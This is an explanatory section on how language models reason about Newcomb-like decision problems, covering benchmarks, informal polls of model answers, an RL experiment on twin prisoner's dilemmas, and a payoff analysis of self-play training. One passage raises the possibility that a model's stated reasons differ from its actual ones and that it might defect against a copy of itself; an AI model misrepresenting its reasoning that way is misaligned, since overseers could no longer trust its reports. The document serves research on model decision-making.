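### What language models say and what they choose

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including arguments about Newcomb's problem, and are often then trained with reinforcement learning. In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors released a dataset of Newcomb-like questions to study how these models reason about such problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later produced another benchmark, DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks results on it, DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and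 written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 are about matters on which theorists disagree, such as whether to take one box.

Models that do better on the questions with correct answers also tend to favor EDT over CDT. This doesn't establish that better reasoning leads to EDT. Most of the questions don't distinguish EDT from FDT or UDT, so the result shows at most a preference for one-boxing and similar choices. The models may also have picked up that preference from people who write about decision theory online, or from the output of other models.

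Informal tests give similar results. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab found that every language model tested took one box. None cited FDT, though some gave similar reasons and others explicitly preferred EDT. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", as people on that forum do but most philosophers would not. In a separate poll, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, the models unanimously took one box, chose to smoke in the lesion problem and gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking. The poll's author calls it an exploration and says that a rigorous version would repeat the questions thousands of times.

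These tests record models' answers to questions about imaginary cases. jacktlab points out that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, and that it might answer differently if asked what it would do instead of what it should do. A model could recommend one-boxing because that is a familiar answer and still defect against a copy of itself if it could gain by doing so.

An experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closer to testing choices. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on the model's choices in games against a copy of itself also made its stated views more favorable to CDT. The training may also have made it slightly more dismissive of LessWrong when told that the forum's users favor one-boxing, but this didn't seem to carry over to other contexts. The post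 calls for measurements in more realistic settings and research on how to prevent the effect.

The work of Bell and colleagues suggests why this might happen, although they studied value-based learners and left other training methods for later research. The two copies have the same policy but choose independently. If each cooperates with probability q, with the triangle and sphere payoffs, cooperating earns 3q − 1 on average and defecting earns 3q. Training that reinforces the more successful attempts will therefore make both copies defect more often, until both earn nothing. If the trainers instead gave both copies the same random numbers and the same prompt, so that their choices always matched, cooperating would earn 2 and defecting would earn 0. The same training would then teach them to cooperate.
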